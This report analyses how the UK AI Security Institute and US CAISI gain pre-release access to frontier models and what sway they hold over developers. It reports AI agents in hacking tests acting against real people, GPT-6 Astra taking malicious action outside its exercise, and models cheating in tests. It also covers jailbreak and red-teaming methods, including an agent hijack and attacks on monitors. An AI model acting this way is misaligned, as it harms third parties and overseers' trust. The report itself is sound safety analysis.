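# Government AI testing institutes and their influence over frontier developers

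## Who the government testers are and how they reach unreleased models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Its US counterpart, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both test some models before their public release, an arrangement known as pre-deployment access. The models come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

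No British law requires developers to show UK AISI their unreleased models, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess the effect of making early testing compulsory. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", but he did not address compulsory testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

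It seems odd that developers give officials early access to unreleased models, sometimes with protections switched off, when those officials can neither demand access nor stop a launch. An unreleased model is a costly trade secret, and showing it to outsiders risks leaks, theft and bad news just before the launch. Perhaps the officials have rare skills, secret knowledge or a good reputation that makes the product look better. Perhaps the companies cooperate because the burden is small, and would stop if it grew. Or perhaps the US government really makes the decision. The reason matters most when a tester and a developer want different things.

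### Two institutes and their changing names

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In a progress report dated 5 February 2024 and listed on its website, UK AISI announced that it had started work on unreleased models. A year later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the institute, changed "Safety" to "Security" and added a team on criminal misuse. The trade journalist Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the department's reason was a focus on serious risks with security implications. He also reported controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in safety.

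In July 2026 a new prime minister broke that department up. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy. The Institute for Government, a think tank, describes a three-way split, with science going to the business department, digital matters to the culture department and AI to the centre. The fact sheet mentions no new powers for the institute. In October 2026 UK AISI's website still described it as part of the old department. The same page puts its technical staff at over 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and offers recruits "priority access to top models", so access also helps the institute hire.

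The American body has had three names in under three years. It grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, formally established it as the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. It signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By then UK AISI had announced an agreement with the US institute to test models jointly and to share model access and staff. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

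In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI. The change signalled an approach that puts innovation first, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), though the institute would still test for vulnerabilities. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick told an awards ceremony that developers would want somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it".

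The centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows the president's vocabulary. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Trump had begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment dated 24 November, uses the new initials. The centre was still called CAISI when it signed its agreements of May 2026, and that name is less confusing.

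The widest set of agreements dates from 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, bringing the total to five developers. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes the reviews as voluntary, although its headline suggests an obligation. Also on 5 May, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and tests of safeguards.

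### One evaluation from start to finish

The companies' own accounts are the best guide to what happens once a developer agrees to testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) details one campaign, in which UK AISI tried from May to August 2025 to break the safeguards that keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse. These safeguards comprise the model's training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 during the campaign, but describes the work as a continuing collaboration that it did not tie to either launch.

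Access to an unreleased model starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. OpenAI, for example, entered voluntary agreements with both institutes. The British government has also signed more general memoranda of understanding (statements of intent between a government and a company) with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. UK AISI noted in its review of 2025 that all three include commitments to work with the institute.

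OpenAI gave the testers broad access, including prototypes of safeguards it had not made public, its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI switched off particular protections on request so the testers could probe one component at a time, and disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

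The testing was red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail as an adversary would. The team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a system's safeguards for many different harmful requests. They wrote some attacks by hand and generated others automatically. The work went in rounds, with UK AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and UK AISI attacking it again.

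The testers reported findings to OpenAI as they arose, rather than giving a single verdict at the end. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, it made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous content. The testers also found product settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed those settings. OpenAI reports that by the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger, because finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

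Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day, describes a broadly similar experience. The company says it gave both institutes models that ranged from wholly unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases. One attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just fix the specific flaw. Both companies chose what to report, and they had little reason to discuss findings they had ignored. Still, UK AISI endorsed both accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

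The public sees much less, usually in the system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September 2026, the day of the model's release, has two passages on UK AISI's work. One covers simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious action outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The other passage, on how easily a monitor could follow the model's reasoning, acknowledges that the institute had limited testing time and did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks rather than just answering. UK AISI published its own post on the simulated attacks on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

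Much of what the institutes find is never published. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The 2026 CAISI model assessments listed on NIST's news page are of Chinese models, and include a joint British and American study of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's findings on American models reach the public mostly through the models' developers.

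### How much of the model a tester sees

"Access" ranges from typing questions into a chat window to holding a copy of the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out a three-level scale of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank.

- With black-box access (AL1), the tester sends queries and reads the answers, with only basic documentation.
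- Grey-box access (AL2) adds a partial view inside. The tester may see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or its raw reasoning, may be able to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen data), and receives fuller documents on its training and safeguards.
- White-box access (AL3) means everything: the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the architecture, the training data and the internal development papers.

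Deeper access allows better tests. A tester who can only send queries can try a limited number of inputs, chooses them by hunch, and may misjudge what caused a given answer. But deeper access also increases the harm that a thief or a careless employee could do. Hurel and colleagues therefore graded each kind of access against each of eight dangers. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm and that an attacker would find the harm much harder to cause without it. The table shows only the high grades.

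| What the tester can reach | Level | Dangers graded high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | AL1–AL2 | Getting round the safeguards |
| Model internals, reading only | AL2–AL3 | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with power to change them | AL2–AL3 | Tampering; getting round the safeguards; use as a weapon; access that outlasts its permission |
| System settings | AL1–AL2 | None |
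| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Reconstruction of the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software environment | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts its permission |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its permission |

Every row carries some risk. Even plain queries get a medium grade for theft, because a rival can ask a model many questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, since a hidden change would affect every later user. The row on evaluation results applies directly to the institutes, because a tester's list of working attacks is itself worth stealing.

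Hurel and colleagues call these grades indicative. They came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The study covers only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, so applying it to a government institute is an extrapolation. The mechanisms carry over, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it, but the likelihoods may differ. A state body presumably has better vetting than a small research group, but it is also a more tempting target for foreign spies.

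On this scale, the access that OpenAI and Anthropic describe looks like a generous version of grey-box. It includes monitors' reasoning, classifier scores and safeguard designs, but neither company mentions handing over weights. If the weights stayed on the companies' machines, a developer could end the access by closing an account. Hurel and colleagues assign the developer every technical control they list, from expiring credentials to sealed computing environments.

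The matrix has no separate row for models with reduced safeguards, though NIST reports that developers frequently supply them to CAISI. Testers want these models because refusals make it hard to measure what a model could reveal about a pathogen, and a criminal may one day find a way past those refusals. The matrix rates the danger of weaponisation through ordinary queries as medium, which is probably too low for a model that refuses very little, because an attacker would need only a stolen password.

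The model itself may also misbehave, a danger that Hurel and colleagues mention but mostly set aside to focus on human wrongdoers. In the summer of 2026, during a routine UK AISI test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) put the number of documented actions at 19 and named the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers deciding how much to hand over now had a concrete example of what can go wrong on the government's side. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and remaining work.

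### What the agreements promise

The May 2026 announcement is the clearest public statement of what the American agreements contain. They provide for evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, and they support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements". They also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. In Britain, companies have made looser public commitments to work with the institute, and the details vary by company. The research partnership with Google DeepMind, for instance, covers shared data and joint publications.

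The announcement gives the purposes of the American agreements but not their working terms. It omits how far before launch a developer must deliver a model, how long the testers may keep using it, what happens if the developer disagrees with a finding, who decides what to publish, and how either side can withdraw. UK AISI's posts about its collaborations omit the same terms. Without them, outsiders have to infer which side has more leverage from how the two behave.

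Neither institute can block a release under these agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations, help with standards and studies of foreign systems, but no power to approve or refuse a model. The duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is in some tension with a partnership with a foreign government's testers. UK AISI has no power to refuse a model either, although there are proposals to give British testers legal powers.

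### Influence, goodwill and leverage

A tester without legal power may still change what a company does. People use "influence" and "leverage" interchangeably for this, but the two are different, and most of the argument depends on the difference.

Influence is any effect a tester has on what a developer does, including effects the developer welcomes. In July 2025 CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could access in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Showing influence requires a finding, a later change that addresses it, and some reason to think the company would not have made the change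 at that time anyway. This case clearly meets the first two conditions and likely meets the third, because by OpenAI's account the attack took real ingenuity to construct.

Goodwill is cooperation that a developer can end without legal penalty. As a small example, OpenAI stopped its systems from banning UK AISI's accounts, and nothing on the public record would have prevented it from turning the bans back on. The signs of goodwill are an absence of penalties and access that grows or shrinks to suit the company. The short testing time on GPT-6 Astra could be one such sign, but it could also mean that the institute had too few staff and too many models to test, so it is weak evidence by itself.

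A tester has leverage if it can make a reluctant developer worse off for refusing. CAISI may be starting to gain some through government purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement for a government platform called USAi. A developer that would lose federal sales by refusing a test would have a reason to accept one it did not want. Proof of leverage would require a case in which a developer complied to its own detriment, such as by delaying a launch or withdrawing a feature, because of consequences that the tester could impose or set in motion. The ChatGPT Agent repair is not such a case, because OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed as much as CAISI did.

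Leverage is durable if it lasts when the developer, or its home government, no longer wants to cooperate. The standard example is a legal duty, such as the European Union AI Act's requirement that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models carry out adversarial testing. Evidence of durable leverage has to come from a period of bad relations in which testing or compliance continued. Years of friendly cooperation cannot provide it, because a developer acting from goodwill and a developer under pressure behave alike until one of them wants to stop. The British institute came closest to such a period in autumn 2026, when Washington asked developers to withhold models from the institute's testers.

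## The argument that technical skill earns influence

The simplest explanation for the companies' cooperation is that the officials are good at breaking AI models. A developer wants to learn about its model's faults before customers and criminals do, so it goes to people who can find them and tends to act on what they report. If that is right, UK AISI does not need legal power to change what companies do.

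The institute and British ministers hold this view most firmly. In its June 2026 advertisement for a new director, the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, UK AISI claimed to have "driven concrete safety improvements" with leading developers and described the next phase as "turning that capability into lasting international influence". In a March 2026 written answer published by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan credited the institute with finding many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November by asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's expertise in evaluating their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He has no power to make them accept this help, so he presumably expects them to want it.

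The developers partly agree that technical skill earns influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both thanked the government testers in 2025 for finding flaws. Thanking a government takes little effort, so the list of known weaknesses that Anthropic gave the testers is better evidence. Sharing it makes sense if Anthropic wanted them to spend their time looking for other weaknesses.

The argument has four steps:

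1. Developers need to find faults in their models before release.
2. Skilled outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss.
3. Few people have this skill.
4. So developers keep returning to the outsiders who have it, and listen to them.

The argument works better for bugs than for dangerous capabilities. Developers want to hear about flaws like the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, because they are bad for everyone and quick to repair. But a tester may also find that a model is very good at hacking. Much of that ability is the programming skill that customers pay for, and the remedy may be a delay or a restricted launch.

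Outsiders will probably find weaknesses that insiders miss, because people who design a safeguard test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. A team that has attacked several companies' defences brings other ideas, and it has no launch date that depends on its attacks failing. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its staff have also attacked the monitors that frontier developers use internally. However, outsiders start with less knowledge of the system, so they depend on what the company shares.

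Scarcity is harder to assess, because the frontier developers employ more of the people who understand frontier models than anyone else. For OpenAI to want UK AISI's help, the institute has to offer something that OpenAI's own staff cannot, such as experience with rivals' systems or a verdict that outsiders will believe.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that developers listen to the testers. A company may think highly of an adviser and still overrule the advice when following it would delay a launch. The argument therefore supports the claim that testers have influence, but it shows that they have leverage only if losing their help would hurt a developer more than complying with an unwelcome finding.

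### People, money and computing power

UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Two years later, the science department reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). Its total staff, including policy, operations and national security, is about 200. The institute calls itself the world's largest government technical team working on AI safety and security. If a team of this size is the largest, that is some evidence that governments find technical skill hard to get.

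The institute's budget is £66 million a year, according to its website. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of funding at the existing rate, though the Treasury did not specify the period it covers. The Prime Minister's Office also cites £500 million of new Budget money, but that sum is split between model testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

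Test results depend partly on computing power. Many of UK AISI's tests set an AI agent a long task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and the agent does better if the tester lets it work for longer. The institute found that raising the usual limits changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be moving. A tester with little money may therefore report that a model is safer than it is. The institute said in a briefing, summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It has also released a tool that saves money by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

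The government had to relax its hiring rules to recruit specialists. The civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, which is slow, while AI companies often take about a week from application to first day. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the regulator let the institute recruit a small number of people outside open competition, after the institute's department argued that the roles needed skills it could not find anywhere in government. The regulator limited the types of role, and candidates had several technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results, enlarged the scheme, and later extended the approach to other organisations.

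Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer when the scheme began, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with these backgrounds know how developers build models and where they are likely to have cut corners. Engineers at those companies may also be more likely to take their reports seriously.

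### Results that no single company has

A developer knows how its own unreleased model performs but not how a rival's does. If the rival publishes a score, the two companies may have run different tests, whereas UK AISI can run the same test on both models.

The AI Security Institute's testing record goes back to November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used that record to show that models could by then complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2026 the institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own machines. On hacking tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

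Comparison also helps a developer interpret its own results. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A company that saw this only in its own model might look for a mistake in its training. If it happens across companies, the cause is more likely to be something they all do, or the tests themselves. The institute can share a general lesson like this without revealing one company's secrets to another, though confidentiality presumably limits the detail it can give.

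The institute's advantage in comparing models is mostly limited to unreleased models and versions with safeguards removed, because rivals can buy access to models on sale and test them themselves. Results are also hard to compare over time. If testers give this year's models more computing time than last year's, part of the apparent progress comes from the extra time, and they have to rerun the older models or adjust for the difference.

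### How Inspect spreads the institute's methods

UK AISI also influences testing that it does not carry out. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, its software for evaluating AI models, as open source, so anyone may use and modify the code. An evaluator specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use and how to score its answers, sometimes with a second model as the marker. Inspect runs the tasks, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs, so that another evaluator can repeat the test or run it on a different model. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities.

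OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the purpose of Inspect as giving researchers, safety organisations, governments and developers a common technical base. Many of them have adopted it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation company Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, built its testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes use Inspect, and they think it could become the industry standard.

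A developer that never spoke to UK AISI might therefore still face tests that run on the institute's software. This gives the institute some say over what counts as a proper test, because evaluators tend to start from tests that are ready to run, and results in a common format are easier to compare. DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations". That description seems about right, given that specialist evaluators with their own systems chose to build on Inspect.

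But open-source software gives UK AISI little leverage. The institute can't punish an uncooperative company by taking Inspect away, because the company can keep using the code it has. Sharing the software also makes the institute's skill less scarce. In June 2026 UK AISI published the playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing system, including how to contain dangerous tests, manage connections to the companies' models and run very large open-weight models on supercomputers. The institute invites other organisations to use it for "building their own AISI". Every organisation that does so spreads the institute's methods and gives developers another place to go for testing. The institute seems to have accepted that trade-off, which is sensible for a public body that wants better testing everywhere, but it weakens the claim that developers must return to UK AISI.

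### Research with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

UK AISI also does joint research with developers. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind, dated 11 December 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications. Its partnership with Microsoft covers testing and research on societal resilience, or how well society copes as AI spreads through critical services.

In both cases, the company appears to provide models and data in exchange for the institute's researchers, test methods and experience with other companies' systems. An earlier project suggests what each side can gain. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material used to train a model. They found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. The study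 gave both Anthropic and the government a better understanding of a threat to all developers' products, including Anthropic's.

Research partnerships probably bind an institute and a developer more closely than a single test does, because an unfinished study gives both a reason to keep talking. But a tester who hopes to publish with a company next year also has a reason to protect the relationship, so joint research may make the institute slower to press an unwelcome finding.

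### Why people may believe a government's results

When a company reports that its model is safe, readers know that it also wants to sell the model. This problem was part of the UK government's case for founding its institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and objected that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency.

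UK AISI has no model to sell, so it does not profit when a product looks safe. It tests competitors with the same methods, and a company that suspected unfair treatment would have good reason to complain. Because Inspect and many of the tests are public, outside researchers can rerun part of the work on released models. In a February 2025 statement on the UK Parliament website, the government committed the institute to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain has a further advantage as an "honest broker" because the institute is not a product of either AI superpower.

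Developers also care whether the results are fair. Learning that its safeguards are weaker than a rival's is more useful to a developer that trusts the comparison. A good result is also more valuable in public if people believe it is fair, although that is a separate motive for cooperation.

The British government, however, has its own interest in good relations with AI companies, because it wants them to invest in the country and supply its public services. The Treasury's October 2026 package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from UK AISI, and the credits do not pay for testing. Still, accepting a gift of that size may make ministers less willing to see a report that embarrasses the donors.

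The institute's publications so far are some evidence against this suspicion. Its September 2026 post reported more frequent simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier OpenAI models, a finding unfavourable to OpenAI. The institute also disclosed the incident that summer in which one of its own hacking tests, a dangerous one, reached the outside world. Disclosing this was candid, but the incident casts doubt on the institute's technical skill, which is its main claim to influence. The published findings cannot settle the matter, because readers cannot know which results the institute kept private.

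### Whether the institute can keep its specialists

If influence depends on skill, it also depends on a fairly small number of people who could earn more elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector and call its technical staff its most critical asset. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly attribute the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and want the government to protect both.

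The institute's technical team roughly tripled in two years, so it has hired faster than it has lost people. But a head count does not show how long people stay or whether the best ones leave first. The Civil Service Commission describes its exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so some turnover is intended. The leadership has changed as well. In June 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell (2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Leung remained and became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*).

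When a person leaves, their methods, software and past results stay behind, which reduces the loss. Skill at breaking new safeguards is harder to write down, and old attacks become less useful as developers fix the flaws behind them. The pay gap is therefore a weakness, but growth on this scale suggests that it has not been crippling.

A more serious difficulty is that the institute's skill and its access depend on each other. Specialists accept lower pay partly because they get to work on models that almost nobody outside the companies can see, and the companies provide those models partly because the specialists are good. If one developer withdrew access for a few weeks, the staff would still be there when access resumed. If several withdrew it for a year, some of the best people would probably leave, and the institute would have less expertise to offer when it most needed to win access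 back.

### Testers who come from the companies

The other common objection is that someone who has worked at OpenAI, has friends there and might want to return may go easy on its models without meaning to. A subtler worry is that such people bring the companies' assumptions with them, for example that a release should go ahead unless a tester finds a specific reason to stop it. Either bias would affect what the institute chose to test, how long it kept testing and which results it chose to publish, so checking the accuracy of its scores would not reveal the problem.

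A move from government to an AI company has already caused a dispute. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". The case shows that the companies recruit from the same circle of people who advise the government on AI, but Clifford was not on UK AISI's staff, and the case is not evidence that any tester has been lenient.

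Some facts weigh against this objection. The institute also employs academics and people from the national security services, who have less reason to share a laboratory's outlook. Former laboratory staff may be harder on their old employers than outsiders would be, because they know which reassurances to doubt. Those who test safeguards also have an incentive to break them, since a red-teamer who finds nothing has little to show. On balance, the objection seems weak for finding bugs but stronger for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, where much depends on judgment and there is no working exploit to point to.

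Onwurah asked the minister whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage through recusal, where the person steps aside from the decisions concerned. If everyone at UK AISI who had worked at OpenAI stepped aside whenever an OpenAI model arrived, the institute would have to test it without some of the people who best understand how OpenAI builds its models.

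## What classified knowledge adds

An AI company can hire a government's best red-teamers by paying them more, but the new hires can't bring state secrets with them. Governments have classified knowledge of how weapons work and what hostile states and their hackers are doing, and they decide who may use it. If testing a model properly requires that knowledge, developers have to go to a government for it.

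Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation*, from May 2026, describes the expertise needed to test for national security risks as "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI "and the government agencies they work with". Anthropic's 2025 account of working with the two institutes credits governments with "unique capabilities" in areas like cybersecurity and intelligence. Both companies were announcing partnerships with the bodies they praised, so their statements are fairly weak evidence.

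### Why a tester may need secrets

To judge how much a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard. For some weapons that knowledge is classified, because it would help anyone trying to build one. A tester without it may be alarmed by an answer that covers only steps anyone could look up, or overlook a dull-looking answer that solves the problem that defeated earlier attempts.

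The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute applies this idea to hacking. Its staff work with government security experts to identify scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm. For each one, they define what a model would have to be able to do and how much expertise an attacker would need to get that help from it. Then they build tests of those abilities and relate the scores to real-world risk. The institute also plans to study which abilities are most likely to be bottlenecks for attackers. Classified knowledge probably helps most in choosing the scenarios and interpreting the scores, while building and running the tests is mainly engineering.

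Breaking a model's safeguards may not require classified knowledge. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. A skilled private team could have done the same. Knowledge of weapons matters afterwards, for judging whether the instructions would work.

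### The American taskforce and the move to the NSA

The American institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, in November 2024 to bring this knowledge into its tests (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The founding members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications. The Department of Energy (2024) listed ten of its laboratories as members, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that work on American nuclear weapons.

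The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological threats, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Members lend it experts and facilities, help develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can presumably use secret material without putting it on a company's ordinary servers.

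In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee model evaluations (Defense One, 2026). The next month, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the intelligence agencies a major role. It orders a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and the NSA's director decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The White House had finalised the voluntary framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

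A second directive that June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-teaming, shared intelligence on threats and help vetting the companies' staff. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and standard testing methods, classified where necessary. It replaced the Biden-era memorandum that the TRAINS Taskforce was meant to help carry out and does not mention the taskforce.

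### UK AISI's links with the security agencies

The British institute relies on other bodies for much of its secret knowledge. In the February 2025 statement that accompanied its change of name, published by UK Parliament, the government named partners including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The institute also has staff from the intelligence agencies and lists national security leaders on its advisory board.

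UK AISI's work with the NCSC goes beyond designing tests. The institute examined Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release, and a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had then worked with the NCSC on advice to companies and regulators. The two bodies also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI, according to the record of the proceedings in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after AI agents acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests that summer. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the NCSC supported the fixes, which included tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. By 1 October the institute could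 resume most of its evaluations.

For ordinary crime, the useful knowledge comes from the Home Office and the police. Government partners helped UK AISI compile questions that a criminal might ask a model, such as how to embezzle money without setting off a company's internal controls. The institute reworded the questions to make a larger set and put them to several models. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The early tests used only text and single questions, so they did not measure what a criminal might learn from a longer conversation.

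It is hard to tell how much classified material goes into the British tests. The institute's research agenda leaves out its work on dual-use science, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and says the work is too sensitive for the institute to publish all its methods.

### A filter for dangerous nuclear questions

The best-documented example of classified knowledge improving a safeguard comes from a different agency, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons. It began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024, and its staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year. The NNSA and Anthropic then developed a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot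 dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

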